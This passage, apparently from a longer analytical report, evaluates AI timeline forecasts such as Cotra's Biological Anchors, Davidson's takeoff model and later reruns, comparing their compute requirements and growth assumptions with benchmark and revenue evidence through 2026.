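On benchmarks, this group's forecasts were close or a little low, except for one that was too high. Some forecasters had help from OpenAI's announcement, soon after the survey opened, that its o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified. But they also correctly expected large further gains. The severe underestimates of 2021 and 2022 came mostly from forecasters who had not followed language models closely or had not yet seen a big jump. This group's accuracy shows that those earlier errors don't reflect a fixed limit on what people can foresee.

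Cotra's forecasts have erred in both directions. She answered the same survey in December 2024, and her January 2026 review found that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. Perhaps because of those errors, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she called this prediction much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

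This forecast dates from 2026, so it isn't a test of her 2020 model. It shows that an experienced forecaster who knew about the earlier underestimates could make another underestimate within weeks. But it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a record can only rise, so checking the forecast ten months early could show that it was too low but not that it was too high.

In August 2026, Cotra checked ten other predictions from January and concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. She had given AI an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores on the whole paper. Planned Obsolescence notes that tasks that are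 easy to specify are easier for AI, so a list of clear milestones probably makes progress look faster than it is on ordinary work.

### Test scores and economic value

A forecaster can be wrong about a benchmark and still be right about the economy, because a benchmark score doesn't measure how much expert work AI can take over. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, close to the 90 percent expected of experts. OpenAI's annualized revenue that year was about $2 billion, far less than would be expected if companies had been rushing to replace professionals.

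Exam questions are short and self-contained and have known answers, while most jobs involve unclear goals, colleagues, unfamiliar systems and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks. Even a test made to resemble real work leaves out much of this. For example, RE-Bench measures research skills, but its tasks are clearly defined and give quick feedback, so Epoch AI doesn't think a high score means AI can automate AI research. Developers also train for well-known benchmarks, which can raise scores more than general usefulness.

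Davidson's measure weights tasks by pay, so proving theorems counts for very little because few people earn a living that way. The mathematical results of 2026 could have come decades earlier than the surveys forecast and still add almost nothing directly to the share of work that AI can do. They would matter much more if the same abilities carried over to AI research, which the FTM treats as a separate and more important kind of work.

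In August 2026, Cotra found no documented case of an AI planning a child's birthday party for 20 guests from beginning to end, though she thought it might be possible with enough effort. A wedding for 100 guests was clearly out of reach. She blamed unreliability and poor judgment, which matter more in a project with many suppliers and guests than in a proof that a computer can check.

Economic effects do not always lag behind test scores. In the survey of 421 people, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, while the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even tripling that revenue, at the top of the range of growth rates many respondents used, would have given $19 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

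## How much computing power transformative AI would need

Nobody can measure how much training compute the AI described in Bio Anchors and the FTM would need until somebody builds it, but six years of larger training runs have made some of the estimates look less plausible.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces such guesses, which predate both models, to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who started from the number of operations a brain performs each second. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train such a system, which is a much larger and much less certain number.

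### Cotra's anchors in 2026

Cotra's estimates of the compute required assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to adjust for algorithmic progress since then. GPT-6 Astra's training probably took about 10^27 FLOP. If methods became 3x as efficient each year for six years, the total gain was about 730x, and the run was equivalent to 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. At Davidson's 1.3x a year, the equivalent is only 5 × 10^27. At 10x a year, Anson Ho's best guess, it is 10^33, though nobody has shown that methods improved that fast in every year since 2020.

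| Anchor | Subjective time per data point | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Late 2026, at 3x a year | Late 2026, at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 10^28 | Passed by 1.9 OOMs | Passed by 5 OOMs |
| Short-horizon network | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 1.1 OOMs short | Passed by 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 3.6 OOMs short | 0.5 OOMs short |
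| Medium-horizon network | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 4.6 OOMs short | 1.5 OOMs short |
| Long-horizon network | 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 8.1 OOMs short | 5 OOMs short |
| Evolution | Not used | 10^41 | 11.1 OOMs short | 8 OOMs short |

The medians are from Cotra's own report because other accounts of it give different figures. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives 10^32, 10^34 and 10^37 for the three neural network anchors. Astral Codex Ten gives 10^45 for the evolution anchor, which is ten thousand times Cotra's median.

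The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Over a billion seconds, roughly the time from infancy to peak productivity, that makes 10^24 operations. This was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the computer game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure to 10^27 to allow for the cruder methods of 2020, and then to 10^28 because developers had already come close to the low end without producing transformative AI. Astra passed even the higher number if methods improved by at least 1.5x a year, which nearly every published measurement supports. Cotra was skeptical of this anchor from the start. CeSIA reports that she gave it a weight of only 5 percent, so dropping it changes her forecast very little.

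Passing an anchor's median doesn't refute the anchor outright, because half of the distribution lies above the median and a developer with enough computation must also spend it on the right kind of training. Cotra's definition of transformative AI is also hard to test, because it depends on how fast the economy would grow if people used the AI everywhere it was profitable. Nobody can observe that while companies are still working out how to use it.

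The short-horizon anchor is now the hardest to defend. Developers will pass its median in about a year if methods improve 3x a year and the largest runs keep growing 3x to 5x a year. If methods have improved 6x a year, developers have already passed it.

Cotra also assumed a limit on how far better methods could lower each requirement. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, the limit was 2 OOMs by 2100, but at 3x a year researchers reached it in a little over four years. The limit may have been much too low, although Cotra suspected in 2020 that gains on existing tasks would not carry over fully to a transformative model. If she was right, the measured rates overstate how close developers are. With the 2-OOM limit, Astra's run is still a hundred times too small for the short-horizon anchor.

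The genome anchor keeps the brain's amount of computation but gives the model only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per subjective second. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly, and developers have since moved towards sparse models, which do less computation per parameter. She was more sympathetic to another reading of the anchor, in which the model is an ordinary network and the genome only indicates how much of its training needs long experience.

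She also made one of the few intermediate predictions in Bio Anchors, as a test of the genome anchor. If the anchor were right, training a model about a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does should have cost a little over $2 million in 2020. She counted the failure of various attempts as evidence against the anchor. An ordinary network of that size would have needed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. OpenAI used about that much computation to train GPT-4, but mostly on text, so GPT-4 is not a proper test.

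The medium-horizon anchor matters most for the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates. Developers still use far too little computation, compared with this anchor's median, for the record to count against it. The long-horizon and evolution anchors are even higher, and only the arrival of transformative AI with much less computation could soon show that they are too high.

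### Cotra's horizon and METR's

Astral Codex Ten confuses two quantities with similar names when it argues that METR's measurements have ruled out the short-horizon anchor. Its argument is that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but AGI has not arrived, so a horizon of seconds can't be enough.

Cotra's effective horizon length is how long a model has to run during training to get one useful piece of feedback, whereas METR's time horizon describes the tasks that a finished model can complete.

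A model's effective horizon in training can be much shorter than the tasks it learns to do. A language model that is learning to predict text has an effective horizon of about one subjective second, yet models trained mostly in this way complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra's report gives an earlier example from Dota, a team combat game that lasts about 20 minutes. OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its quick tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra also thought that skills learned on short problems might carry over to longer ones, and that a model could chain short steps of reasoning into a long argument. METR's results therefore support the short-horizon anchor, if anything, since they show how much a model can learn from quick feedback.

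Training models to reason complicates this, because a model may now write at length before it is graded. Developers don't publish how much of their training works this way, and the mix matters a lot. Cotra considered a simple case in which 80 percent of the data has the shortest horizon, 80 percent of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is then 15 subjective minutes. If both figures are 20 percent instead, it is 4.4 years, which raises the training requirement by five orders of magnitude.

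### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much computation a language model would need to imitate human experts so well that a skilled judge could not tell the difference. Their method, the Direct Approach, was meant to work without comparisons with the brain or assumptions about horizon length. They reasoned that if nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be at least as competent as the scientist.

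They used the Chinchilla formula, in which part of a model's loss, E, remains however large the training run. If E is the natural unpredictability of human writing, then the remainder, loss − E, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote it. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90 percent sure needs an average of about

k = 1.76 × s / (loss − E)

tokens. Here s is the slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. The 1.76 comes from the 90 percent standard.

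Nobody had measured s or knew what k should be, so Epoch AI polled its staff. The median for s was 53, and the answers for k centered on about 21,000 tokens, nearly four average scientific papers. With these values, loss − E has to fall to about 0.0044, compared with 0.24 for Chinchilla. By the published formula, that takes about 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett settled on the same figure as an upper limit on the compute needed to match people over lengths greater than a typical paper.

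The estimate is an upper limit because a model can be competent without passing for a person. A Go program, for example, may play moves no human would and still win. Developers have since moved toward training models to reach correct answers as well as to imitate text.

The limit is extremely sensitive to the guesses behind it. Loss falls so slowly with computation that making k ten times larger raises the requirement by 6.5 OOMs. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the requirement over 13 OOMs. Barnett had complained in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Bio Anchors' range of plausible requirements was as wide as 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, and his own method isn't obviously more precise. Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for k and s in *Now this is forecasting*, and the median date moved a few decades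 later. The scaling law is another source of error, since a rough calculation with the same k and s and the corrected fit published in 2024 gives about 3 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^35.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed ways to narrow the range, which Bio Anchors did not. To measure s, volunteers could read text one word at a time and signal when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a machine had written it. Applying the method to chess or Go, where the computation needed for expert play is known, would show whether the limits it gives are sensible.

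Epoch AI converted its upper limit into a central estimate by moving each compute requirement two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, toward 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. This lowers a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32. Epoch AI also assigned less probability to requirements close to what developers had already used. Combining the adjusted requirements with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

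Barnett's personal estimate of the compute requirement was also centered near 10^32 FLOP, but his median date was about 2045, partly because he expected regulation and other delays. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he wrote that the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Three years later, there is little evidence to judge it by. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2023, Astra's run is equivalent to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, still more than three orders of magnitude below the central estimate.

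### From 10^36 to 2 × 10^32

John Crox's 2025 revision of the FTM, which Astral Codex Ten relied on, extrapolates the required computing power from what AI can already do. Crox estimated how much work the systems of late 2024 could automate, then followed Davidson's curve to 100 percent automation.

He first estimated the effective compute of those systems. For Llama 3.1 405B, he calculated compute directly from what Meta had published, then adjusted for algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2022, which gave about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For OpenAI's o1, he used the model's price as a rough guide to its size and got about 10^27 FLOP.

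He then judged that such systems could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, weighted by pay, and considered 1 to 10 percent reasonable. His indirect evidence was that the best models of late 2024 had matched people who worked for about four hours on METR's research tasks. As a sanity check, he reasoned that 1 percent would mean researchers earning $500,000 a year were willing to pay about $500 a month for AI tools, which seemed, if anything, too low.

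Davidson's central guess was that going from 1 to 20 percent automation takes 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 to 100 percent takes another 4. On that curve, a system at 2.5 percent is about 5.4 orders of magnitude short of full automation. From a starting point of 10^27 FLOP, that puts full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with Davidson's estimate of 10^36.

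| Share of AI research tasks in late 2024 | 4.5 OOMs from 1% to 100% | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10^31 | 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 2.5% | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^34 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^32 |

The table keeps Davidson's proportions, with a third of the distance below 20 percent. Crox's aggressive scenario combines a starting share of 10 percent with a distance of 4.5 OOMs, and his conservative one combines 1 percent with 8 OOMs, so his estimates of the requirement span almost five OOMs. The distance matters more than the starting share. Raising the share from 1 to 10 percent lowers the requirement by 1 to 2 OOMs, while widening the distance from 4.5 to 8 OOMs raises it by about 3. Evidence about the starting share can be obtained, but the distance is still Davidson's guess, which Crox kept unchanged in his central case.

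The drop from 10^36 is also smaller than it looks. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives his requirement for 2020 methods and Crox's is for 2022 methods, so two years of progress at 3x a year account for a factor of nine. Crox also used a share of research tasks to set the requirement for all work, although research is easier to automate than other work in the FTM. If 2.5 percent of research corresponds to 1.25 percent of all tasks, Crox's requirement triples. The two corrections raise it to about 6 × 10^33 in Davidson's terms, still more than a hundred times below his figure.

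### What 2026 adds

The two versions of the curve give very different estimates of how much AI can automate today. Astra's run is equivalent to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP with 2022 methods. At that level, Crox's central curve implies that the best models can automate about a quarter of AI research tasks, compared with 8 percent in his conservative scenario and 46 percent in his aggressive one. Davidson's original curve implies that they can automate less than 1 percent of all tasks.

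That last figure looks too low. By Davidson's own rule of thumb, AI's share of cognitive work passed 1 percent in 2026 if each dollar of AI revenue replaced about three dollars' worth of human labor, which is a modest assumption. There is no comparable evidence that the share has reached a quarter.

METR's time horizons don't measure how much AI speeds up research. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Estimating the speedup from horizons would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand. The horizons are also uncertain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks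 alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

In 2026, AI proved famous theorems, but in a trial that Epoch AI ran in November, no model met its standard for an employee. Neither result is much evidence about the share of tasks AI has automated. Proving theorems counts for almost nothing in a measure weighted by pay, and an employee has to handle nearly everything a job involves. A model that did two-thirds of the work well and spoiled the rest could not hold the job, although it might have automated far more than 20 percent of the tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence that full automation has not arrived, but weak evidence about partial automation.

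Davidson made one guess about a level of compute that developers have since passed. In 2023 he thought that AI trained with 10^27 effective FLOP could not readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Assuming algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, Gemini 1.0 Ultra reached 10^27 by the end of 2023, and the best systems of late 2024 were well beyond it. Even in Crox's aggressive scenario, those systems can do only 10 percent of AI research tasks, which are easier to automate than most. The guess almost certainly held, but it was not demanding, because it would have held whether performing 20 percent of tasks took 10^28 FLOP or 10^34.

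Davidson used this guess to cap the effective FLOP gap at 9 orders of magnitude. If Astra, at 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, also falls short of 20 percent, the cap drops to about 6. If Astra reaches 20 percent, either the gap is wider than 6 orders of magnitude or full automation needs less than 10^36 FLOP.

His remaining evidence on the gap was mixed. Extrapolating from the GPT models suggested that mastering some language benchmarks would take about 4 OOMs more compute than mastering others, and he expected real work to vary more than benchmarks do. If 20 percent of tasks needed training on horizons of ten seconds and the rest needed horizons of a month, the gap would exceed 5 OOMs. But companies often have to redesign a job before they can hand over part of it to AI. AI might then have to be nearly able to do the whole job before it could readily do a fifth of it, which would make the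 gap small.

The uneven abilities of the 2026 models are evidence for a wide gap. Davidson's lowest estimates, of 1 to 2 OOMs, came from comparing brain sizes, and he acknowledged that they ignored the possibility that AI would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as the 2026 models are. But the unevenness could also come from developers concentrating their training on certain tasks, in which case new data might close much of the gap without much more computation. The FTM has no input for training data, so such a change would appear in it as a sudden improvement in algorithms.

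### The unobserved end of the curve

Crox's method requires the whole curve relating compute to the share of tasks AI can do, and so far researchers can observe only its lower end. Suppose they agreed that AI could do 5 percent of tasks with one amount of compute and 20 percent with a hundred times as much. They would know the slope between those points, but the share might rise much more slowly with compute over the last tasks. A few kinds of work that models learn very badly would barely affect the total until AI could do nearly everything else, and could then add several orders of magnitude to the compute required.

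Each record-size training run that falls short of transformative AI rules out only a little more of the low end of the range of possible compute requirements. A run of 10^30 effective FLOP that fell short would give almost no evidence about whether the requirement is 10^33 or 10^36.

Even after someone trains AGI, the amount of computation required would remain uncertain. The first developer to train it may use more than necessary, so the amount used would give only an upper limit. If that AGI depends on an invention that no amount of computation could have replaced in 2020, Davidson's requirement has no true value.

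## Whether the errors lay in the numbers or in the models

John Crox reran the FTM in 2025 with corrected inputs, which moved its dates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the result to conclude that Cotra's and Davidson's models were sound but that they had got one important number badly wrong.

### What the rerun changed

A single run of the FTM's interactive version with Davidson's best-guess settings gives full automation in 2040, compared with a median of 2043 across his runs with varied inputs. Crox raised the growth of effective compute in the model to about 12x a year, in line with Epoch AI's measurements. He also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, inferring the lower figure from what he thought the AI of late 2024 could do.

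| Effective compute required | Davidson's growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

According to Alexander, the model gives 2030 when it runs on Epoch AI's numbers. But measured growth alone moves the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change, to late 2028, comes from the lower requirement, which depends on Crox's own judgment that AI could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks in late 2024. Growth accounts for three to five of the roughly eleven years between 2040 and late 2028, and the requirement accounts for six to eight, depending on which change is made first.

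The 2030 date comes from a separate exercise. Crox doubted that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the data centers needed to sustain the same rate of growth after 2030, so he wrote three scenarios, two of them with slowing growth. The scenarios also differ in how much AI could do in 2024 and how much more progress it still needed to make.

| Scenario | Growth of training compute | Algorithmic progress | Full automation |
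|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Stays at about 4x a year | Stays at 3x a year | 2026 |
| Central | Slows from 4x to 2.5x | Slows from 3x to 2.25x | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | Slows from 4x to 1.5x | 1.5x throughout | 2035 |

Crox gives the mean as 2030, which is about the simple average of the three dates. He attached no probabilities to the scenarios, and he calculated them in a spreadsheet that leaves out AI's help with research until the last year before full automation. The feedback that distinguishes the FTM from Bio Anchors therefore has little effect on the 2030 date. The aggressive scenario will almost certainly fail, since only a few weeks remain before its date.

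### The same calculation without feedback

A toy model shows what the feedback contributes. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, then

years = log(required compute / starting compute) / log(yearly growth)

The largest training run in 2022 used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. From that starting point, reaching 10^36 FLOP takes 29 years if compute grows 2.5x a year and 11 years if it grows 12x a year. Reaching 2 × 10^32 FLOP takes 20 years at the slower rate and 7 years at the faster one.

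| Required | Growth a year | Toy model | FTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2.5x | 2051 | 2040 |
| 10^36 | 12x | 2033 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 2.5x | 2042 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 12x | 2029 | Late 2028 |

With slow growth, the FTM's dates are about ten years earlier than the toy model's, because investors recognize AI's potential and AI starts to do research long before the requirement is met. With fast growth, the two models nearly agree, because feedback has less time to matter and the FTM limits the largest training run to a tenth of the world's AI computation, which slows growth that would continue in the toy model.

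Which error was worse also depends on the model. In the toy model, correcting growth moves the forecast 18 years earlier, and correcting the requirement moves it 9 years earlier. In the FTM, the shifts are 5 and 8 years respectively. Davidson had already built a later speed-up into the FTM, so it included some of the missing growth without the correction. Alexander's emphasis on growth therefore suits Bio Anchors, which has no feedback, better than the FTM, which Crox reran.

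Constant growth also runs into limits that neither Cotra nor Davidson included. Suppose the 12x consists of 4x from computation and 3x from algorithms. The run that meets the lower requirement in 2029 would then take about 7 × 10^28 operations and cost about $15 billion, at Grok 4's price and with hardware getting 1.5x cheaper each year. The run that meets the higher requirement in 2033 would take 8 × 10^30 operations and cost more than $400 billion. Crox estimated that power would start to constrain runs at around 10^29 operations, data supply at 10^30, and communication inside data centers at 10^31. The 2029 run is just below all three limits, while the 2033 run exceeds the first two. Whether leaving out these limits is a serious flaw in the models therefore depends on the training requirement, which nobody knows.

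### Two figures for the growth the models expected

Crox compares measured growth with an expected 2.5x a year, and Astral Codex Ten compares it with 3.6x. Davidson's settings explain most of the difference. The world economy grows 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on computation grows 19 percent, and the largest run's share of that computation grows 55 percent. Inputs to software research grow 18 percent plus population growth, which is about 1 percent, and each doubling of these inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Together this gives

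1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.19^1.25 ≈ 2.4

or 2.7 if the rates compound continuously, as Davidson's figures elsewhere imply. Crox's 2.5x is in between. None of these factors includes cheaper hardware, which improves very slowly in the FTM's early years. If hardware improves at Cotra's rate of 1.32x a year instead, 2.7x becomes 3.6x. Such an exact match may be luck, but hardware is probably the main reason the figures differ.

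Neither figure applies to the whole simulation. With Davidson's settings, the largest run reaches its maximum share of the world's computation around 2029. After that, its computation grows only about 25 percent a year, not counting the effect of cheaper hardware.

The share of the error explained by faster algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Measured in orders of magnitude, it is about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x, but a little over half of the gap between 2.5x and 12x, where growth in computation explains the rest. Alexander's claim that both forecasters came close on spending is hard to reconcile with Cotra's forecast of 1.4x annual growth after 2025. Epoch AI's trend for training costs is 3.5x a year, and even the slower record since GPT-4 is about 2x.

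### Correcting algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to a forecast that still looks good in 2026. Cotra, however, set both a rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on the total gain from it. The table shows the calculation repeated for the median of the medium-horizon anchor, with her 2020 inputs for spending and hardware unchanged.

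| Required computation halves every | With Cotra's limit of 3 OOMs | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Cotra) | 2046 | 2043 |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2046 | 2039 |
| 7.6 months (3x a year) | 2046 | 2032 |

With the limit in place, the rate makes no difference, because the developer waits for cheaper hardware either way. At 3x a year, methods reach the limit in 2026 and the developer waits twenty years.

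Alexander's claim holds if one also drops the limit. The date then moves to 2032, but methods have to become more than 700,000 times as efficient as in 2020, and no study has directly observed a gain of that size. Besides changing 30 percent to 200 percent, the correction therefore requires an assumption about how long the improvement can last, for which six years of data are weak evidence.

### Yudkowsky's case against the method

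Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that better inputs could not make this kind of forecast reliable. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they can hardly measure the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of it requires. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

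Yudkowsky's best argument is an analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in unrelated ways. They may differ as much in how they use computation, and a forecast based on the brain's computation seems more reasonable only because people know much less about those differences.

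*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the criticisms its author had heard, but defends the framework as a way to set limits on when AI will arrive rather than to find the exact date. If a known but wasteful method would work with some amount of computation, AI should not arrive much later than the date when that amount becomes affordable. The essay concedes that a breakthrough outside the model could bring AI much sooner. This is a problem for anyone who treated the headline date as having even odds, because the argument supports it only as a limit on how late AI should arrive.

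Yudkowsky also objected to the bounding argument because nobody knew that the wasteful method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. This was his most testable guess, and it looks wrong. OpenAI has probably used almost 50 times GPT-4's computation since, and even models without reasoning training have kept getting better. Developers also changed the designs, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described, but the results so far support the view that more computation would keep improving the models.

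He also proposed a test against history. If better methods only halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, someone using the methods of early 2017 should be able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its computation. Likewise, someone using the methods of 2006 should be able to build a program that plays Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used.

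*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an early review of the FTM, cites an experiment in which transformers had no advantage over the older LSTM design at 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP of training compute, but above that their advantage grew as the 0.18 power of compute. At GPT-2's scale, about 10^21 FLOP, the advantage is roughly threefold. Gundlach and colleagues found larger advantages, of 8 to 29 times. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that Cotra's rate was too slow, perhaps far too slow, but a multiplier can still describe the change. A multiplier probably can't describe the change in Go, because researchers in 2006 did not know how to train networks with many layers, and a larger computer would not have solved that problem.

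The dispute is thus partly about whether the years to AGI will be more like 2017 to 2026 or more like 2006 to 2017. So far they have been like 2017 to 2026, which Alexander takes as a success for Cotra's bet that progress would be smooth and measurable. It is a success, but only for the progress developers have already made.

### Thirty years away

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was suspicious. He cites the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always expect strong AI in about thirty years, and in 2020 Cotra's median was 2050. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that comparing the report with earlier forecasts does little to undermine it. Later forecasts support this reply. In 2022 Cotra's median was 18 years away, and in 2025 Crox's date was only about five years away. If the framework produced whatever sounded reasonable from any starting point, and thirty years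 always sounded reasonable, the later dates should have been in the 2050s.

But the sense of what sounds reasonable may have changed too. One commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened her timelines through several changes to the model, rather than simply by raising that rate. She could have made those changes in 2020 too, so she did have freedom, though that doesn't show that she used it to reach a chosen date.

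Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's dates were too late because either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander credits him for this. The reasoning about the direction of the error is good, but the argument doesn't include a date. The closest Yudkowsky came to giving one was an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious. A forecaster who says only "earlier" takes less risk than one who publishes a distribution, so it is hard to say whose method did better.

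### Guesses that average out and guesses that don't

A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 defended Yudkowsky by looking at when rough estimates work. If someone multiplies *n* guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the typical error of the product is

0.3 × √n orders of magnitude

With five guesses, the combined error is a factor of almost five, which is often good enough. But the calculation fails if one guess is unrelated to the quantity it is meant to estimate. Averaging several anchors reduces error when the methods measure the same quantity with independent mistakes, and it expresses uncertainty when each method describes a real possibility. It doesn't correct anchors that came from a faulty process.

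The critic was especially unimpressed by Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. An economist's central forecast of 2.5 percent growth could be reasonable even if the same forecast gave a tenth of the probability to the end of the world and another tenth to gifts from aliens, but a government would be right to question the rest of the work.

The best reply is that errors in the requirement move the date only in proportion to their logarithm, so poor anchors do less harm when growth is fast. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 10,000, the toy model's date moves by ten years at growth of 2.5x a year, and by less than four years at 12x. But this reply relies on hindsight, because Cotra expected slow growth, which made the requirement matter a great deal. In 2020 the critic would have had the stronger position.

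### Fragile inputs and too much confidence

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism than Yudkowsky's. He argued that, despite its elaborate structure, Bio Anchors depended mainly on one assumption, that Moore's law would keep making computation cheaper. After enough decades of falling prices, a developer could afford almost any amount of computation needed. He also said that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

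Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that developers seem likely to reach AGI before Moore's law fails. This is fair for the early part of the forecast, but Nostalgebraist had a point about the later part, because almost all progress after 2040 in the medium-horizon example comes from cheaper hardware. Nostalgebraist's aside about algorithms has held up even better. He had no better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, but he saw that a 169-page report depended heavily on a number its author had barely studied.

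Alexander thinks that using distributions instead of the single values Hobbhahn objected to would have revealed how much algorithmic progress mattered. Distributions would certainly have widened the range of dates, and the forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as many people now expect. But under the medium-horizon anchor, varying the rate of algorithmic progress while keeping its limit fixed would have changed nothing at the median, so a sensitivity test would have needed to vary the limit too to show its effect.

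Hobbhahn also put his own numbers into Cotra's model two years after she published it. He assumed that algorithms improve 1.5x to 1.7x a year, lowered the estimate of how much computation a model needs relative to a brain, and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors.

| Inputs to Bio Anchors | Median year |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | About 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | About 2032 |
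| Kokotajlo, as he recalls it | About 2030 |

His estimate of algorithmic progress was still well below the 3x that Epoch AI reports, and he wrongly expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra expected. He still got a much earlier date, mostly because he changed the requirement. This is further evidence against blaming a single input.

### Investment and the shape of the automation curve

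The FTM's rule for investment leaves out expectations, so a better number alone can't fix it. Crox defends the rule by defining "wake-up" more strictly, as the point when investment is heading for trillions of dollars a year throughout the supply chain. The hundreds of billions announced by early 2025 fell short of that. Wake-up by this definition could be happening about now, since capital spending is projected to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. That would fit the model's predicted date, but it doesn't explain the earlier investment boom.

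The rerun does not explain the boom either. To match the record, Crox raised the rate at which AI training takes over the world's chips, which users of the model set by hand. He did not change the growth of total semiconductor spending because he saw no large increase in production yet. For algorithms, he kept Davidson's 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research inputs and made the inputs grow 2.4x a year, so that efficiency would grow about 3x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). That input growth is plausible if computing for experiments counts as an input, because OpenAI's computing budget has grown even faster. But since Crox entered the observed growth into the model, the rerun cannot test the mechanism that was supposed to predict it.

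Another critic read the model's code and found a problem with how it relates effective compute to automation. If T is the requirement for full automation and G is the effective FLOP gap, the code sets the requirement for 5 percent automation at

T / G^(9.5/7)

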